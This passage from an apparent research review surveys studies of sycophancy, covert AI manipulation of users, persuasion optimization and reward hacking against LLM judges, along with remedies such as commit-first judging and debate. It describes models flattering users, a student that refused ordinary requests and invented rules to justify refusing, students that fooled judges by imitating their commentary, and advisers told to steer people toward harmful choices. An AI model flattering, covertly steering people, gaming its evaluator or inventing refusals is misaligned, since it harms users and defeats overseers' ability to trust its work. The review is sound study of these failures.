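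Later work with simulated users had similar results. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on its conversations with a mix of ordinary and biased users. The assistant became more dishonest even when only 10% of the users were biased.

### Training on real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment on a live chatbot. A reward model predicted whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained one version with a moderate weight on this prediction and another with a heavy weight, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to a version trained without it. Each version received at least a million prompts.

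Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. The heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often respond warmly to a goodbye. The experiment used real users' reactions both to train the chatbot and to measure the effect of that training. But training seems to have changed mainly the chatbot's personality, and Love reactions can't show whether its answers became less accurate.

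OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On April 24, 2025, it began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

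OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

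A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. The flattering answer then has the higher total score if the thumbs signal has more than 60% of the main signal's weight. Above that threshold, stronger optimization makes flattery more common, in line with Shapira and colleagues' theorem.

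OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping the model's behavior, so probably only their use as an additional reward was new in April.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Such trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured what the update had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called that decision wrong.

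The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned a test phase for volunteers and said it would pay more attention to experts' impressions and to users' long-term satisfaction.

This is probably the best-known case of a feedback loop with real users, but the evidence about its cause is limited. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. We also don't know how many people the flattery misled. Some users recognized the flattery, since OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up.

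### Do people prefer agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users tend to give agreeable answers better ratings. Experiments support this, but only up to a point.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less agreeable model's, both in a study of hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that AI models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do in response to the same kind of request for advice.

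Stanford (2026) reported that participants who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet rated it as no less objective than the other model. Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how it affected them.

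Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be very sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Two hundred people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

People liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they gave it an average of 3.66 for respect and 3.76 for satisfaction. The very sycophantic version averaged 4.47 for respect, and the version without special instructions averaged 4.41 for satisfaction. People also became less sure of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the version without special instructions.

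In a separate test, the models answered factual questions while a user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the version without instructions with 60%, and the very sycophantic version with 9%. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the instructions had affected how often they gave in rather than their knowledge.

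The ratings came from discussions of questions with no agreed answer, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, which people may have disliked more than the disagreement. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

The two sycophantic versions got no more approval than the one without instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people generally found moderately affirming answers the warmest and more flattering ones less warm. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also found no preference for greater sycophancy among 1,500 participants.

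User ratings might therefore push a blunt model towards agreeing with users, but only up to a point. However, a minority of users may want more flattery even when the average user does not, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat such users differently. A preference too weak to detect with about 50 people per version can also influence a model trained on millions of ratings.

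People's approval of an adviser is also a poor guide to its influence on their decisions. In Schwardmann's experiment, the model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it was also informative. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

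None of these experiments trained a model on its participants' ratings. The sycophancy either came from how the researchers set up the model or was already there. The experiments help show which answers ratings would reward, but not how training on those ratings would change a model.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues instructed a model to work against the people it advised. PNAS published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

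The 233 participants considered either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with one best option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

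All the advisers were versions of GPT-4o with access to the participant's personality profile. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. Another had a hidden target, with 100 points for winning the user over to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same target and a list of psychological tactics. The preprint reports these results:

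| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned possible ulterior motives | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
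| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned possible ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The preprint is inconsistent about the first row. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. According to the summary of the published version in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a harmful option by roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

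The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported this as people choosing badly five to eight times as often, which confuses odds with frequency. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A rise from 28.3% to 61.4% slightly more than doubles the frequency but quadruples the odds.

Most people found the misaligned advisers helpful, but for financial decisions the neutral adviser still scored 11 points higher than the adviser with only a hidden aim, so training on these ratings would have favored honest advice. For emotional decisions, the difference was less than one point, so training would have given the neutral adviser almost no advantage.

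The psychological tactics lowered the ratings and made more participants suspicious, but did not lead more participants to choose harmful options. If a developer trained a model on such ratings, bad advice in a plain, friendly style would probably be rewarded more than obvious manipulation. Sabour and colleagues did not train a model, so this is a guess. Their participants also made hypothetical choices between unbranded products, with no money at stake.

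Expertise may not offer much protection. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, asked 225 physicians to make diagnostic and treatment decisions in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician unknowingly used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

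The harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and reduced the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. When the AI had these instructions, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of them reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected that it was systematically steering them. As in Sabour and colleagues' study, the model misled people because it was instructed to. The results show how badly oversight can fail, but not how likely training on approval is to produce such an adviser.

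### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, optimized models on people's changes of opinion rather than their ratings. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. They stated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

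The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This best-of-N selection applies fairly light optimization pressure, since with N = 12 the KL divergence is at most about 1.6 nats per reply.

For two open Llama models, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Their 12 replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier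 conversations produced no significant gain.

Information seems to have persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, while some psychological techniques did worse than that simple instruction. The Llama models also made more factual claims when the reward model selected their responses. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate, possibly because a model that has to keep supplying evidence for one side runs out of strong evidence that is true.

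This study comes close to a full feedback loop with real people, since participants' reactions determined which replies later participants saw, and the researchers also measured accuracy. It differs from ordinary RLHF because the models were instructed to argue for one side, and because selection changed which reply participants received without changing the model. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where invented statistics were more convincing than vague reasoning.

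### How plausible errors get past readers

Readers can also miss errors that nobody trained or instructed a model to make. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several unnamed language models in three rounds. The evaluators were supposed to consider criteria such as correctness, relevance, consistency and groundedness (whether evidence supports the answer) separately. But they often confused these criteria and relied on an overall impression that depended on form and fluency.

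As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. Oliveira and colleagues attribute these errors to the combination of the model's plausible text and the reader's shortcuts. For example, a reader may take a realistic citation as support without opening it, or fill a gap in an argument without noticing it.

The study can't show exactly why evaluators became less careful, because the tasks and the scoring method both changed in each round. But it suggests that annotators differ less from users than their instructions imply. Even when a developer asks annotators whether an answer is correct, their ratings may instead measure how well it reads.

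Readers may also adopt a model's reasoning as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyze data. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

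Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. If the agent had argued just as successfully for a wrong option, a reviewer probably could have learned little from the specialists' own explanations about where the error came from.

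## Language models as judges under the same training pressure

Language models are useful stand-ins for human evaluators because researchers can freeze them, so any rise in their error rate must come from the student's answers. A model can also supply the thousands of verdicts that reinforcement learning needs, so the student can train directly on those verdicts instead of on a substitute for them.

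A reference-free judge receives the question and the student's answer but not the correct answer. Developers use such judges where no answer key exists. Researchers study them on tasks that do have a key, which they hide from the judge.

### A student that grades itself

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged its own answers. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, Zhou paired them for DPO, with the accepted answer as the preferred one. Zhou ran two rounds of this, repeated the experiment three times, and tested the trained model on 1,319 other questions.

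The student had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length first, which kept its accuracy near 20%, although the same model solved about 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge. Zhou suppressed the reasoning so that the student would give many wrong answers, which training could then make more convincing.

The share of answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. After training, the gap between approval and accuracy was 73.5 points, close to the maximum of about 79 possible with accuracy that low. In a smaller test with five rounds of training, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not change.

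Because the model graded itself, it could have become a more lenient judge. The frozen copy described earlier shows that leniency was not the whole explanation, and Zhou found the same with larger models. The original judge's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The judge that was strictest at the start approved the most by the end. The wrong answers it approved after training were shorter on average than those it approved before, so the student had not just learned to write longer answers.

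As the control described earlier showed, rewarding correct answers instead of approved ones left the gap almost unchanged. The new errors also worked on judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
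| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all approve | 44% | 55% |

The rise was 20 points or more for every Qwen judge but only 9 for Llama, so what the student learned seems to have been only partly specific to its own model family.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy. In the other two, neither approval nor the false positive rate rose.

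### Where the effect was small

Students that answer most questions correctly give few wrong answers that a judge could mistakenly approve. When the 4-billion-parameter student could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a variant of the math problems, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the student started at 89%, and approval stayed slightly below accuracy.

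These small gaps are weak evidence about the judge's quality. In the 84% case, the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers after training.

Llama-3.1-8B also showed a weaker effect as student and judge. Zhou attributes this to its strictness at the start, when it approved just 13% of its own wrong answers. That may be the reason, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge was also fairly strict at first and later became less strict.

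The pattern also appears outside school math and without training. In another of Zhou's tests, a small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and chose among them by its own judgment. With one program to choose from, its approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points. With 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report without controls, describes something similar in commercial systems for contract review and code quality, where an automated search for better prompts exploited the judge's errors.

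### Why a panel of judges did not solve it

Requiring all three judges in the table's last row to agree barely helped. After training, they unanimously approved 55% of wrong answers, while Llama alone approved 57%. If their mistakes had been independent, the unanimous figure would have been 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%. Zhou considers this the most favorable of the three runs, which averaged 65%.

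The judges' errors overlap because every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a student's wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and each of three judges approves 80% of the plausible ones and 20% of the others. Each judge then approves 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would approve 12.5% of wrong answers, but here they all approve (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that share rises to 51%.

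Zhou proves a general version. Let q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) be the judges' chances of approving a wrong answer with plausibility s. If all three increase with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃).

Other voting rules have the same problem, as long as an extra approval never counts against an answer. Under any such rule, a more plausible answer is at least as likely to pass as a less plausible one. The proof assumes that the judges have only plausibility in common, and it would not apply to a judge whose verdict depended on something else, such as running the program.

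Training the student on the panel's joint verdict raised the share of wrong answers the panel approved from 41% to 73%. The share approved by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the student's answer. With that answer in view, the judge still approved 72% of the wrong ones. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the student's answer as correct only if they matched. The false positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the student's answer was visible throughout.

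Zhou's explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one has already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found a related effect in seven of eight model judges, whose verdicts shifted when the researchers showed them invented scores presented as results of earlier evaluations. In a numerical test with GPT-4.1, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning reduced the effect.

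A simple bound explains why committing first can work. If the judge's own answer does not depend on the student's, it will approve a wrong answer only when it has made exactly the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes any mistake at all, so

false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions.

A judge that solves 93% of the problems independently and compares its answers with the student's can approve at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate is 1.2%, which is lower because two wrong answers to a math problem usually differ. A judge that approves 72% of wrong answers can't be comparing them with answers it reached independently. Either the student's answer influenced its solution or it never really solved the problem.

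False approvals did not rise when the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem independently. Zhou hid the student's answer until the judge had finished its own, and the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. But the student's math accuracy stayed flat.

Some of the benefit may come from a higher token limit. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems independently had up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning and writing, while the ordinary judge had 256.

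The bound is useful only if the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap between approval and success from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight solutions, and the two best from each round served as the starting point for the next. Visible tests determined half of each solution's score, and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, gave the other half. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

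One task was to merge overlapping or touching time intervals. Under the ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another failed despite scoring well. The winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

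On a task about reading durations from text, having the judge commit to its own solution first raised the number of bad programs with good scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's solution accepted malformed input. In one run, the final programs passed 67% of hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution, while their average score was 0.99.

Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve some tasks beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so committing first may have worked on that task partly by luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 bad programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task. Only two tasks were informative, but they show that a more capable model can be the worse judge of a particular problem.

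Developers don't seem to have adopted the method. Gozel found 24 relevant default configurations in eight popular evaluation tools, and none made the judge commit first. Nine included an instruction to reason step by step with the answer already in view, much like the one that failed in Zhou's experiment.

### What sets the speed and depth of exploitation

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, calls this the gap account and compares it with a judge account, in which the judge's quality matters and the student's ability does not. If the gap account is right, a judge that is good enough for today's student may fail with a more capable student, whereas under the judge account it should hold up about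 equally well with both.

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 students on GSM8K with GRPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter student started at 33% accuracy and the 1.5-billion-parameter student at 61%. The judges came from several model families and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The more strongly the judge favored "Yes", the higher the student's reward. In 11 of the 12 student-judge pairs, the judge was at least as large as the student.

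To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the student had used up:

depth = (false positive rate now − false positive rate at the start) / (1 − false positive rate at the start).

If a judge approved 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the depth would be 40/80, or 50%. The table gives the depth after 100 to 150 training steps and each judge's AUC before training at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

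| Judge | AUC, smaller student | Depth, smaller student | AUC, larger student | Depth, larger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 0.68 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 82% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 37% | 0.87 | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 83% | 0.70 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 67% | – | – |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 99% | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 85% | – | – |
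| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | 0.70 | 98% |

No combination of judge and student raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, and several lowered it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from approving 57% of the smaller student's answers to approving 91%, while that student's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so it was capable of improving but the judges' rewards failed to bring that about. The smaller student gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the judges.

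Most of the wrong answers that the judges approved were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger student correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best of the judges, scored this answer 0.82 out of 1. Of 220 approved answers that Wang classified, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip like this one, and 28 misread a quantity in the problem.

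Before running the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang chose two pairs of combinations for which the accounts disagree. In one pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge evaluated the smaller student and the 7-billion-parameter judge evaluated the larger one. The first judge was further ahead of its student in size and measured skill, so the gap account predicts that exploitation should not come sooner there. But exploitation reached a depth of 50% after about 26 steps in that combination, compared with 90 in the other. The second pair also contradicted the gap account, with 19 steps compared with 37.

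Across all 12 combinations, depth had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so better judges gave way less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, which chance could explain. The difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, and neither measure was clearly related to speed. Wang defines the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the student's accuracy. For any one student, the second term is constant, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically. With only two students, the data provide little basis for distinguishing an explanation based on the gap from one based on the AUC.

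Size is also a poor guide to quality across model families. Within each family the larger judge held up better, but among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters the depth ranged from 37% to 85%.

The experiment barely tests judges that are clearly weaker than their students, which is the case the gap account is mainly about. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its student, and it solved almost as many of the problems (58.5% versus 61%). It failed almost completely, but so did the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the same student, so there was hardly any room for one to fail more than the other.

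Kenton and colleagues used harder math and larger models, and their student did overtake its judge. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the problems. The student, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, began slightly below that. Unlike Wang's students, it first became more accurate, reaching about 73%, but its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to sound authoritative and to add text written to look like the judge's own commentary. These changes in the student's answers made the judge check less, even though the judge's parameters had not changed. Its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

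They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and exploitation came faster. This result fits the gap account, but it also fits the judge account, because weakening a judge lowers its quality. A better test would pair one fixed judge with many students, ranging from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

### Which flaws a student finds

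A third possibility is that speed depends on how well a student's habits match a judge's flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with much cruder errors, replies with no mathematical content that some judges still approve. Their judges did have the correct answer to compare with. For each type of empty reply, they measured how often the student produced it before training and how often the judge approved it. They call the product of these two rates the exposure.

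Suppose 4% of a student's answers are of one type, which the judge approves 20% of the time, and 0.3% are of another type, which it approves 90% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the first type earns about two rewards per step and the second about 0.7. The first should spread sooner, although the judge is far more vulnerable to the second.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the type with the highest exposure spread first. The type the judge approved most often spread first in only six of them. Later in training, a type with higher approval could take over if the student still produced it. The original model almost never gave empty replies (19 in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of them to its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without these examples, no exploitation occurred.

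Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which a share q get approval, GRPO gives each approved answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially approved about 20% of answers, giving an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems, they approved about 64%, giving an advantage of 0.7. A false approval therefore counts for more when the student rarely earns a real one. If this holds for subtler errors too, neither the judge's quality nor the gap between judge and student fully predicts the speed, because the student's habits and the task's difficulty also matter.

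### What carries over to new questions

Zhou and Wang both tested their students on questions that had not appeared in training, so the students had learned something general about what the judges would accept. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a different result for short factual answers. They trained students of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge approved its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, but the difference fell from 34 percentage points on training questions to 3 on new ones, because the students had mostly memorized which wrong answer to give to which question.

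A test with an artificial grader confirmed this. The grader approved an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern for a student model to learn. After the student was trained against it, the grader approved about 84% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions and 35% of its wrong answers to new questions.

The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, students gave long answers to new questions too. This probably explains why the math experiments came out differently, since a worked solution can look careful on any problem, while the name of a city offers much less to imitate.

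A student model also learns its judge's mistaken doubts. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, its student then refused to name 98% of such capitals, although it had known them before training. It could still name most of them when the researchers blocked the answer "I don't know". Using a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, so the panel shared this error.

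### Judges that reason before scoring

Most of these judges gave quick verdicts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more thought helps on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores, and some also learned to write out its reasoning first. The researchers then trained three students against each of these smaller judges.

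Student models exploited every judge that scored directly, without reasoning first. Their rewards approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, so the training appeared to succeed.

Liu and colleagues read the answers of the highest-scoring student, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented rules to justify refusing and praised its own responses. The gold judge gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred the student's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark.

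A falling gold score usually signals overoptimization, but the score didn't fall here because the student had found errors that the gold judge shared. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and without that step, their students no longer scored well with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that learning the reasoning process matters for a good judge. It may also mean that the smaller judges had copied the gold judge's weaknesses closely enough for a student to find them.

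A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how well its students would score with the gold judge after training. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which scored answers without reasoning first, agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (88 against 86, where 100 is perfect), yet its students' gold scores collapsed. More reasoning seemed to help, since students of judges that wrote about 1,000 tokens before scoring got higher gold scores than students of judges that wrote an average of 43. But given how the best student earned its scores, it is unclear whether the higher-scoring students were more helpful.

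### How far the comparison with people goes

The cleanest experiments used small models and grade-school math. Zhou's student models had at most 14 billion parameters and Wang's at most 1.5 billion. Kenton's team and Gozel found exploitation with much more capable models, so it isn't limited to small ones, but the exact rates probably don't carry over to people. Anyone who stops to add 5, 8 and 28 will notice that the answer isn't 31, whereas Wang's judges had no chance to write out the sum.

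A frozen judge also can't learn, so it makes the same mistake on the thousandth answer as on the first. A teacher who had caught a few wrong totals in otherwise neat solutions would start checking the last line. The experiments therefore probably overstate how long people would keep approving the same kind of error.

Experiments with model judges may understate the risk in other ways. Model judges don't get bored, and they don't have to rush to meet a deadline, as Wen and colleagues' human evaluators did in the reading task. People can also be swayed by courtesy or a wish to be agreed with, and these influences hardly matter in arithmetic.

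A model judge and a student model often have more in common than a person and a model do. Kenton and colleagues note that their two models have similar architectures and training data, and that a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways. In Zhou's experiment, errors rose most among judges from the student's own model family. A person might resist some of the answers that fool model judges and fall for others that no model judge would accept.

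Suppressing the student's reasoning left it little chance of finding the correct answer, and accuracy barely rose even when Zhou rewarded correct answers. The shortened stories in Wen and colleagues' reading task raise the same concern. Wang's larger student is better evidence because it improved when rewarded for correct answers but not when rewarded for a judge's approval.

People, like judges, could commit to an answer first, for example by solving a math problem before looking at the student's solution. But a long report or a large program may have no single answer to compare with, and writing their own version would take people as much work as doing the task without the model.

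## Ways to keep evaluator errors from growing

Requiring a model judge to commit to its own answer before grading helps only on problems it can solve, and judges on a panel tend to approve the same wrong answers. Other remedies are meant to help an evaluator who couldn't do the task alone, or to keep the model being evaluated from benefiting from the evaluator's errors.

| Remedy | What it changes | What people did in the tests |
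|---|---|---|
| Debate with a critic | What the evaluator sees | Judged debates, but did not supply training feedback |
| Feedback in hindsight | When the evaluator judges | Used and rated the finished chatbot |
| Prover-verifier games | What the student is rewarded for | Checked the finished solutions |
| Agreement penalty | What the student is rewarded for | Nothing |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | How the student reads the feedback | Nothing |
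| Fresh labels in each round | Which answers the evaluator judges | Labeled answers at some labs, but not in the controlled study |

In all the training experiments described below, a model, a program or an answer key supplied the feedback. The human tests therefore don't show whether a student model trained on people's verdicts would eventually get around the remedy.

### Adding a critic

An evaluator who overlooks an error may still recognize it when someone points it out. In a debate, a second model argues against the student's answer before the evaluator decides.

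The critic can be useful without catching every error. The evaluator described earlier approves 75% of correct answers and 90% of convincing wrong ones, so strong training favors the wrong ones. If a critic prevented half of the wrong approvals but also a tenth of the right ones, the evaluator would approve 67.5% of correct answers and 45% of convincing wrong ones, so correct answers would be rewarded more often. With the same losses on correct answers, preventing just over a quarter of the wrong approvals would be enough.

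Early tests of debate with people used questions about stories. Experiments in 2022 found no significant benefit from debate for human judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when language models debated and the judges couldn't read the story. Both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when judges can read the story, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judges lacked. In some of these comparisons, the advocate had to defend an assigned answer, which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

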